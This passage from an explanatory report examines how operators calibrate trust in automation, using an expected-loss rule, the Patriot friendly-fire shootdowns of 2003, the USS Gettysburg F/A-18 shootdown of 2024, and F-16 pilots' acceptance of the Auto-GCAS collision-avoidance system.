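| Operator has time and training | 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.0 | Rely |
| Time pressure | 0.3 | 0.75 | 3.9 | Manual |

The system is equally reliable in all three rows. When r is 0.75, relying on it is better only if the operator notices more than about 53 percent of anomalies in time.

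Researchers have used similar calculations before. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis published in 2000 by Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman, gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses the chance of a failure, the rates of misses and false alarms for both, and the benefit or harm of each right or wrong decision. Freedy and colleagues compared a robot's expected losses with how often its operator overrode it. They classified operators as overtrusting the robot if they rarely intervened despite high expected losses, and as undertrusting it if they often intervened despite low ones. They tried this on only one person and did no statistical tests.

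The rule above leaves out the burden of monitoring. In the second row, relying scores one point higher than manual control, so manual control is better if the monitoring needed to keep d at 0.8 lowers the score by more than one point.

It also leaves out unnecessary interventions. If the operator wrongly overrides the system in 10 percent of the missions without an anomaly, and each mistake adds a loss of 15, the expected loss rises from 2.0 to about 3.4. Manual control is then better again. An operator can raise d by intervening at the slightest doubt, but may lose more through false alarms than the extra detections save.

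The terms can also affect each other. Suppose engineers reduce the chance of an anomaly from 5 to 4 percent, but the operator becomes less watchful and d falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The expected loss rises from 2.0 to 3.1, even though the system is more reliable.

Finally, the rule allows only for full recovery or none, and it measures every kind of harm on a single scale. A late intervention may save a drone but lose its target, and a commander may refuse any avoidable risk of killing a friendly crew even if the average loss looks acceptable. For a new system, nobody may know p well enough to use the rule.

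### Known and unknown anomalies

Knowing about an anomaly and being able to manage it are separate advantages. The table shows the four combinations, using the values from the rule, with an expected loss of 2 when the anomaly is manageable and 5 when it is not. An operator who does not know about the anomaly is assumed to expect almost no trouble.

| | Manageable | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The operator relies on the system and corrects the fault. | The operator works manually where the fault can occur. |
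| Unknown | The operator relies on the system, which happens to be right, but may lose too much trust when the fault appears. | The operator relies on the system, which is wrong, and may learn of the fault only from the damage. |

A camera that is always wrong by 20 metres is a known and manageable problem. Railway automation that performs badly during disruption is also manageable, because signallers expect this and can set the routes themselves.

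Operators can know about a fault and still be unable to manage it. Suppose a crew knows that its software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 20, but has five seconds to decide and no second source of information. Knowing the error rate helps the crew decide whether to use the software, but not which labels are wrong. The students who searched sonar images for mines had a milder form of this problem, because they could check each alarm against the image.

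If a drone drifts off course over an empty field, its operator may see the drift on the map and take over without needing a warning. The danger afterwards is undertrust, because an operator who does not understand the cause may stop using a drone that is still useful. Lee and See report that when a fault persists, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it.

Operators can do least about an anomaly that is both unknown and unmanageable, such as a software error that mislabels friendly aircraft only at an unusual angle. Neither confidence nor an override helps if the label looks normal and the launch follows within seconds. Protection has to come from outside the crew, such as from testing, an independent check on the label, or limits on what the system may do alone.

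The two advantages overlap in practice because operators who know about a fault can watch for it, which raises d. An experiment on the four combinations would therefore need to vary both the briefing and the means of intervention. It would also need to record how often operators noticed the fault, to separate the benefit of expecting it from the benefit of being able to correct it.

### Operators who overrate their ability to intervene

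The rule depends on the operator's real ability to intervene, but operators act on the ability they think they have. Someone who expects to notice 80 percent of anomalies but actually notices 30 percent expects to lose 2.0 points per mission by relying on the system. The actual loss is 3.9 points, almost a point more than under manual control. Such an operator could know exactly how reliable the system is and still rely on it too much.

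People can overrate themselves relative to machines. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which participants had more confidence in their own ability than in automation, even though the automation copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another experiment, sailors and other personnel who stayed awake searching sonar images became more confident in their false alarms. Neither experiment measured people's confidence that they could step in when automation failed, so neither shows how common it is to overrate that ability.

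Overconfidence can also lead to too little reliance. If operators wrongly believe that they will lose 1 point under manual control instead of 3, they will switch off a system that would have lost them only 2. Operators who overrate both their manual skill and their ability to notice anomalies might make the right choice by accident, because the two errors can offset each other. Telling crews to be less confident in general could therefore correct one error and leave the other to distort their choice.

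Time pressure probably leads crews to overrate their ability to intervene. Operators who practise on one drone, after an instructor has warned them to expect a fault, may handle nearly every one. The same operators might handle far fewer while supervising four drones and answering the radio. Lee and See note that some researchers would give the automation final authority when a person has too little time to act. This avoids false confidence in human intervention, but also prevents the person from stopping a correctly executed action against a wrongly identified target.

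Operators cannot easily discover the mistake through experience. If an anomaly occurs in 5 percent of missions, a crew will meet about five in 100 missions. It would notice four of them if d, the probability of noticing an anomaly, were 0.8, and one or two if d were 0.3. The crew could tell which value was right only if somebody also counted the anomalies it missed.

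## What happened when air defence crews fought with faulty systems?

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile units destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. After a shootdown, investigators can reconstruct the anomalies the crew missed. Public accounts of these two US cases are detailed enough to separate what the equipment showed, what the crews knew about its faults and what they could still do.

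The accounts have gaps because the Army's inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns are classified and the Navy blacked out much of its report on Gettysburg. Investigators also study incidents that ended in a shootdown, not those in which other crews met the same faults and held their fire. The two cases can therefore show how a fault leads to a shootdown, but not how often.

### Patriot's automatic mode

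Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar detects objects, its software classifies them, and a crew of two in a van oversees the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to an older system called Safeguard. The US built Safeguard to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer could fight almost the whole battle and commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning that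 they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, so operators had few points at which they could influence the software's decisions.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. It began using the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Hawley heard anecdotes about near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. In 1992 he drafted a paper on the dangers of relying on the automatic mode and tried to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, but he says he failed.

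### Ten seconds to judge a Tornado

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the main combat phase in 2003. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriots destroyed both aircraft, killing three aircrew.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew saw a threat to its own battery. Patriot had no general air defence role in this war, but the rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley's (2007) review of the Army's work on Patriot's human factors.

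The crew should have been able to use IFF to check the label. But the version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly in Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. The panel was not surprised, since the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

With more time, the crew could have asked somebody else what the object was, but the panel found weaknesses in communication too. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships could not routinely exchange and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

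The operators had the authority and the means to hold fire. But they lacked time and a second source of information, so they could not have used a warning about IFF to determine whether this object was an aircraft. Holding fire would also have endangered the crew if the label had been right.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, a workaround that produced an extra combination of settings:

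| | Launchers ready | Launchers on standby |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Fires only if an operator authorises it | Cannot fire |
| Automatic mode | Fires unless an operator stops it | Holds fire until a launcher returns to ready |

The second shootdown began with a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. At the battalion command post, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

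The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile where the track had led the interceptor, but it detected the F/A-18.

Hawley's earlier accounts differ from his 2017 account on two points. In 2007, he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In 2017, he wrote that the track was false. If so, better software for telling aircraft from missiles might not have prevented the launch, and even a perfect IFF query might have gone unanswered, because there may have been no aircraft at the position on the screen. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he also wrote that units adopted the standby practice after both shootdowns. Only his 2017 account describes it as contributing to the second one. The practice may have begun after the Tornado shootdown and spread after the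 F/A-18 shootdown, but the public documents don't show whether it did.

According to the 2017 account, the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The workaround made this mistake easy, because standby let people veto every launch, but they had to give up that veto to prepare a launcher. A crew that had practised "ready" as a preparatory step would have had good reason to expect that no missile would launch yet.

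An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, because it believed there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers that belief hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had hit the F/A-18. An outsider cannot judge between the board and Hawley without knowing what was on the screens during the missile's flight.

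### Why the crews trusted Patriot so much

During the 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, destroying both aircraft, so 18 percent of its engagements were friendly shootdowns. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, or about 20,500 for each shootdown. The rate per engagement better reflects the decisions crews faced, because a crew only has to make a decision when the system reports a target.

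The sonar operators faced the same base-rate problem when mines were rare. If Iraq had fired 90 ballistic missiles and Patriot had still shot down two friendly aircraft, friendly aircraft would have made up about 2 percent of its targets. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. The same trust in the same software would therefore have been warranted in a war with heavy missile attacks, but it was too high in this one.

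The 18 percent figure is also a poor estimate of Patriot's error rate in future wars, because it comes from only 11 engagements in one war and leaves out any false targets that crews declined to engage.

Hawley reports that the Army had evidence before the war, from a series of operational tests, that Patriot could misclassify targets, but that this information never reached training or battle procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody checked in testing whether they could.

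Patriot crews learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised their training for emphasising rote drills over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. For these crews, doing the job correctly included accepting the labels Patriot gave its targets, whether or not they trusted those labels.

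Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He was concerned about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In an email, he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", a pattern familiar from vigilance research. Hawley's team agreed that crews had relied too much on the automation, but traced the cause to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the crews' overreliance was "misuse" of automation that resulted from "abuse" by its designers.

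Hawley had warned the Army, so he has some stake in finding that the shootdowns were predictable. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automatic operation, and the Army's own board criticised what it called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Their agreement makes his explanation more credible, although all three relied on much of the same evidence.

### What the Army and Air Force changed

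Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Units then needed authorisation for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to obtain it. In Hawley's view, this removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units did not fire again in that phase of the war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

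The military had gone from trusting Patriot without question to hardly using it. The restriction protected friendly aircraft and did little harm because the missile attacks stopped, but commanders could not have known that they would. If the attacks had continued, the decision would have looked like disuse of a system that had just engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and one as a probable success. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had authority over Patriot's shots.

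#### Weapon Safe

Engineers later replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe. It prevents automatic launches in the same way, but the operator has to consent explicitly to engaging a track, so an order to prepare no longer also gives permission to fire.

In automatic mode, the system fires if an operator spends ten seconds trying to understand a strange track, but Weapon Safe also makes it hold fire until the operator approves the launch. This protects friendly aircraft, but if the track is a real missile, the missile gets through. The best default therefore depends on the threat. In Iraq, there were thousands of friendly sorties for every missile, so there was a strong case for requiring approval. In a mass ballistic missile attack, having to approve every shot could overwhelm operators.

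An operator who has learned to accept every label the system assigns will also consent to every launch. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone sits at the console. Weapon Safe allows a crew to refuse a launch, but the crew needs training to know when it should.

#### Training

The Army added scenarios like those in Iraq to its training and began teaching crews how to question Patriot's labels. It also accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient.

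In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software, written partly to correct the problems from Iraq, along with a larger command post. Hawley reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He also reported that the unit in the test had not met its training objectives, so the results cannot show how much of the problem lay in the software. Still, different people with newer equipment could make similar mistakes, which is evidence against blaming the crews of 2003 alone.

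Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air defence school on a demonstration course built on deliberate practice, in which experts coach trainees through difficult cases. He judged the results positive. Units became able to get the extra training equipment, but he wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the Army had done little to restructure the teaching. In the same article, he quoted the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had concluded from a more recent test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017, Hawley was still seeing similar incidents in tests when events didn't follow the script. His accounts end there, so they don't show how Patriot crews train today.

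### USS Gettysburg's degraded picture

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was coordinating air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it. They were fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. Gettysburg used Aegis, a combat system that combines data from radars and other sources to help a crew track and engage targets. People, not Aegis, decided to fire the missiles on the night of the shootdown, so the case is about their trust in the ship's data.

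The ship had known problems when it deployed, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. They affected IFF, the Link 16 network, through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, and Cooperative Engagement Capability, which pools sensor data. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) give the most detail on the state of the equipment:

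| Source of information | Condition before the shots |
|---|---|
| Link 16 | Many losses in the preceding days and hours, including an outage of about three hours that evening |
| IFF | Intermittent faults, including outdated data, missing replies and a failure to match IFF data with the pooled tracks |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
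| Radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
| Voice radio | Some messages went unacknowledged |

Each of these sources could have helped the crew notice an error in another. If four independent checks each fail to identify a friendly aircraft one time in ten, all four will fail together once in 10,000 times. If each check degrades until it fails half the time, all four will fail together once in 16 times. A crew used to the more reliable checks may not realise how much protection it has lost, because every screen still shows a picture.

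#### What the watch team believed

Gettysburg did not take part in planning the air strikes that the carrier launched that evening. The air defence briefing had not received full approval and did not reach every unit involved. The Houthis then responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's commanding officer, who called his superiors to voice concern.

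As the jets returned to the carrier, observers on Gettysburg believed they had all landed. But two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air, one of them a tanker that had recently refuelled the other. Both were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

The watch team did not know that IFF wasn't working. TWZ reports that information about the failures had not moved properly up the chain of command. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working correctly.

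As with the soldiers' identification devices, the chance that an "unknown" contact is friendly depends on how often friends fail to reply. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 friendly jets and 20 enemy missiles approach the ship over several weeks. If IFF fails to identify one of the jets, about 5 percent of the unknown contacts are friendly. If it fails to identify 12, about 38 percent are friendly, and a crew should be very reluctant to fire.

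Knowing about the IFF fault might not have prevented the error, because a crew that believes every friendly aircraft has landed will conclude that an unknown contact is hostile however badly IFF performs. Gettysburg's crew falsely believed both that IFF was working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. These beliefs supported each other, since the missing friendly replies seemed to confirm that no friendly aircraft were left in the air. In Meyer's terms, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado complied with a false alarm, while Gettysburg's crew relied on the absence of friendly replies, which gave them nothing on the screen to check.

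#### Two missiles in about a minute

Gettysburg fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC on 21 December (early on 22 December in the Red Sea). The crew of the tanker jet first thought one missile was heading for a drone. When it changed course towards them, they ejected, and it destroyed their jet.

The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. They accelerated and kept their hands near the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea, and the crew landed safely. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

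A military lawyer was the first on the carrier group's staff to notice something seriously wrong. The lawyer saw friendly-aircraft symbols on what others had taken for a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, investigators found that the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

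Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so a faster order could have stopped the second only if someone had recognised the error almost at once. After the second launch, it could have protected only the third jet and any others still in the air. The group's best chance to prevent the shots came earlier in the evening, when somebody could have counted the aircraft that had landed or told the watch team about IFF.

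### How much was the crew's fault?

The Navy's investigators put most of the blame on Gettysburg's commanding officer. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

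Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators as saying that watch teams "across" the carrier group had sufficient information and time to prevent the incident. But the captain may not have received information held on other ships. The lawyer could see friendly symbols while Gettysburg was treating the same contact as a missile, which suggests that the group's failure to share information mattered as much as one person's judgement.

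There are better reasons to hold the captain partly responsible. He knew that commanders had reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, so he had reason to ask which jets were still flying. Investigators also concluded that he had been able to understand and mitigate the ship's equipment faults and its crew's lack of proficiency. He had far more time to do so than the Patriot crew, who had a few seconds to judge the Tornado. A captain is responsible for the condition of the ship's systems and for what the watch team knows about them, whereas Patriot's operators had no say in the design of the automatic mode or the length of their training.

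Training and command also contributed. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and one official told investigators that the group had needed more than two days of sailing together to learn what did not work. The investigation concluded that the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the equipment's condition and the group's lack of proficiency.

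U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives a narrower explanation. Its summary attributes the incident to too little joint training and cohesion, and to a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. It does not mention the faults in IFF or Link 16. Yet Navy officials told reporters the same day that the IFF software problem had affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. They also described 15 new training initiatives. Because many ships shared the fault, it cannot alone explain why this one fired that night, but leaving it out makes the crew's mistake look less understandable than it was.

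Hindsight is a problem here too, because the investigators knew the contacts were friendly when they judged which clues the crew should have noticed. The Washington Times (2025) quotes them as citing "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, but a clue that stands out in a report can be easy to miss after hours of missile and drone attacks. A fairer test would put other trained crews in a simulator with the same displays, the same faults and the same false belief that every jet had landed. If most of them fired, the case against this crew would be weak.

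The evidence against individual crew members is weakest in the Tornado case, where the operators had seconds to decide, no reliable second source and instructions to trust the system. It is somewhat stronger in the case of the F/A-18 in Iraq, because the tactical director gave the order that released the launcher and the operators could have aborted the missile. Gettysburg's captain had the most opportunity to prevent a mistake, though his superiors and the engineers who maintained the software had opportunities too.

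A warning about IFF would probably have helped Gettysburg's watch team more than error rates have helped participants in experiments, because the team could have acted on it. The team could have radioed the carrier to ask which aircraft were still in the air, and treated "unknown" as a reason to wait for an answer.

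## How did F-16 pilots come to trust automatic ground collision avoidance?

Many F-16 pilots at first opposed automatic ground collision avoidance, which briefly takes the controls away from the pilot, even though engineers had designed it to keep pilots alive. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, had learned to accept the labels on their screens without question.

The US Air Force brought the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) into service in 2014 to guard against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when the pilot is disoriented, overloaded with tasks, or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, calls ground collisions the leading cause of lost F-16s and F-16 pilots.

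### How the system works

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its flight path, and compares that path with a profile it builds of the ground nearby. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

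Two arrowheads, called chevrons, warn the pilot that a fly-up is coming. They move in from the sides of the head-up display and meet when the manoeuvre begins. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots can also overrule the system in advance by switching it off. A pilot who distrusts it may therefore fly without its protection.

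### Why pilots resisted

Pilots met Auto-GCAS with "fierce resistance", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. Fighter pilots train to be self-reliant and to make life-or-death decisions themselves. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) found that some people in the Air Force believed ground collisions "weed out the weak", which would mean a good pilot doesn't need the system. Nearly every test pilot they interviewed mentioned a colleague who had died in such a crash, yet the pilots tended to describe Auto-GCAS as good for others rather than something they needed themselves.

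Rumours also damaged trust in the system. Some people said it didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed was carrying it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system. Koltai and colleagues blame similar names and acronyms, the programme's long history, and possibly its opponents.

Work on the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) began in 1984. The first version relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and engineers added the terrain map in the early 1990s. The Air Force ran out of money for the work in 1996, so the team turned to Sweden for support. In 2003 the US defence secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study of the options then found that ground collisions were as frequent as before despite numerous warning systems, and that fighters could meet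 the target only with Auto-GCAS. Its supporters presented it as an improvement in combat as well as safety, because combat systems were usually funded first.

### The 1.5-second limit

The designers gave Auto-GCAS three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. A system that prevented more crashes but kept interrupting missions would have broken the second rule, and pilots would probably have switched it off, as they had with earlier warning systems.

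The team ran flight tests in 1997 to find out what pilots would consider an interruption. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the point where it would only just clear the ground, but they found earlier recoveries a nuisance.

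Earlier efforts had set the limit as a height above the ground, but the time a fixed height allows depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. As a simplified example, an aircraft descending at 200 metres per second covers 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. With a fixed 300-metre margin, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second would pull up three seconds early, twice as early as pilots accept.

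The limit also explains why the system had to take the controls. A pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning must sound at least half a second before the limit. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible for this task. Their argument assumes that an early warning annoys pilots as much as an early fly-up, which may not be true. But an automatic recovery also works when the pilot is unconscious and can't respond to a warning.

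The 1.5 seconds also have to include a margin for small errors in the system's map or navigation, and that margin can't exceed what pilots will tolerate. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the ground collisions in past records. They accepted that limiting false alarms so strictly might cause the system to miss some collisions.

### Test pilots and engineers

Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led a study of trust in Auto-GCAS from 2012 to 2014, before the system entered service. His team surveyed, interviewed and observed 15 experimental test pilots. All had flown with the system at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The team also surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them.

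Lyons and colleagues report that avoiding false alarms did the most to build the test pilots' trust, which fits the laboratory evidence on false alarms. The pilots had also seen the system prevent collisions in repeated tests. They liked the automatic fly-up because it resembled the recovery they had learned in training, and they said it never began before they would have pulled up themselves. Many respected the engineers, which gave them some confidence in the system before they flew with it. They were also more likely to believe a recommendation of new technology from another pilot than from a manager or an engineer.

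Eleven test pilots marked their trust on a graph, first as they remembered it at the beginning and then as it was when they made the marks. A diagonal line represented trust that matched the system's capability. Most pilots started well below the line and ended just under it. They described the remaining gap as "healthy skepticism", a habit from their training. The engineers' trust changed in a similar way, and they said they had withheld it until they had test data.

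The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the pilots rated both the system's capability and their own trust in it. A pilot who overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would have appeared perfectly calibrated. Test results would have provided an independent measure of capability.

On a ten-level scale of automation, 64 percent of the pilots and 80 percent of the engineers said they would accept level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the person. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels. Experience may have made pilots more accepting, or pilots who liked the system may have worked with it longer.

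Koltai and colleagues warn that their participants may have favoured the system because they had helped develop it. The research team may have been biased too, since Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of all three papers, had also worked on the technology. The studies explain convincingly why these pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS, but a squadron pilot who first hears of it in a briefing might react differently.

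### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

The next studies focused on F-16 pilots. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year field study with visits to air bases in the US, Italy and South Korea. The Air Force also released a large survey in April 2015.

Richardson analysed survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, collected soon after Auto-GCAS entered service. He used the technology acceptance model, in which people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Pilots' views of how useful Auto-GCAS was were strongly related to their use of it, and ease of use was moderately related to usefulness. These results make sense for a system that works in the background and requires almost no action from the pilot. But a single survey cannot establish whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or came to find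 it useful by flying with it.

About 12 percent of the pilots surveyed, or roughly 17, had experienced an activation. The others based their opinions on briefings, other pilots' stories and flights on which the system didn't activate. Those flights gave some evidence that the system doesn't interfere, but none that it will pull the aircraft up when the pilot is unconscious.

This makes stories of saved pilots important. Lachance reports that in February 2015 Auto-GCAS was credited with its first save, of an F-16 over Syria. The researchers hoped for more such news as they worked to improve trust in the system. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, give an official count of four confirmed saves, but not the number of pilots aboard. That count is more than nine years old, so the total is probably higher now.

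If about 17 pilots had experienced an activation by the time of the survey, and the Air Force had confirmed only four saves two years later, at least 13 of those pilots had an activation that was not a confirmed save. Some may have triggered the system deliberately, and others might have recovered in time by themselves. Some fly-ups may have been unnecessary. A record of saves does not distinguish these cases, so it is weak evidence of how well the system keeps to its nuisance limit.

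*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler et al., 2017) reports the first year of interviews with operational pilots. The researchers found that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable performance, including saving lives, raised their trust. Pilots also said that activations did not harm reputation, which the researchers had not expected. If this includes the pilots' own reputations, it suggests that the culture had become more forgiving, because an activation can reveal to a whole squadron that one of its members nearly hit the ground.

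### Flying lower because the system is there

The designers didn't want Auto-GCAS to change how pilots fly, but three of the 15 test pilots thought it would, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. Some pilots liked the chevrons because they let pilots pull up before the system did, but others feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could get. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons could change how operational pilots fly too.

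Some extra risk would not cancel the benefit. If the system prevented 98 percent of collisions, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many collision courses to crash as often as they did without it. However, the 98 percent figure refers to past accidents, and pilots who deliberately fly close to mountains may meet different conditions, including places where a small map error matters more. Koltai and colleagues suggested a simulator experiment to test whether pilots who see the chevrons fly at different heights from pilots who don't.

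### Were the faults really in the hardware?

Pilots in the field study attributed the system's faults to hardware problems, and Ho and colleagues count this attribution among the influences on how trust developed. It could have kept pilots from losing trust that the system deserved, because a failed sensor on one jet is little reason to doubt the system on other jets.

The same explanation could also lead pilots to overlook a design fault, much as students who knew why an aid might err kept trusting it too much. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the software shared by every jet has a defect. With the defect, each jet shows a certain fault on 10 percent of flights. Without it, hardware problems cause the same fault on 1 percent. After one jet shows the fault, the chance of a software defect rises to about 34 percent, so hardware is still the more likely cause. After a second jet shows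 it, the chance rises to about 84 percent, so a pilot who still blames hardware is probably overlooking a software defect.

Blaming hardware also doesn't make the current flight safer. Sound software can't help an unconscious pilot in a dive if the sensor feeding it data has failed.

The pilots' explanation of the faults probably kept them from losing justified trust in the system, which had done well in tests and had saved aircraft in service. But the interviews record only what pilots believed about the faults, and maintenance records would be needed to show whether mechanics found broken parts and whether the faults stopped after repairs. Without those records, the finding that pilots trusted the system "appropriately" depends partly on the pilots' own diagnosis of the faults.

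Healthy scepticism limits the harm if the diagnosis is wrong. A hidden fault can harm a pilot who flies as though the system might not work only if the pilot also makes a mistake or passes out. A pilot who has started to fly lower because of the system is in greater danger.

### How a targeting system differs

Auto-GCAS only has to keep the aircraft from hitting terrain, which doesn't move and which engineers can map before the flight. A targeting system has to recognise objects that an enemy may hide or imitate, in places where its designers may never have tested it.

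Waiting also helps Auto-GCAS more than it helps a crew judging a radar contact. A collision becomes more certain as the aircraft nears the ground, and by the time the system acts, almost any pilot would agree that it is time to pull up. A radar contact may be just as ambiguous when the crew has to decide as when it first appeared. For radar contacts, engineers therefore have no obvious counterpart to the 1.5-second limit, which is late enough for operators to welcome the machine's action but early enough for it to work.

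Success is also easier to recognise with automatic ground collision avoidance than with a weapon. When the system pulls a jet away from the ground, the pilot survives and can tell the squadron. A crew that fires on a distant target may not learn for some time what it hit, as happened when Patriot shot down an F/A-18. Stories of apparently successful engagements could then build trust in target labels that nobody has checked.

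Ground collision avoidance rarely activates, and a Patriot crew may also wait months before it fires. The F-16 pilot can let the system finish the recovery and then take back the controls, so an unnecessary fly-up usually only interrupts what the pilot was doing. The Patriot crew, however, must decide within seconds whether the system has labelled a target correctly, and an unnecessary launch can kill someone.

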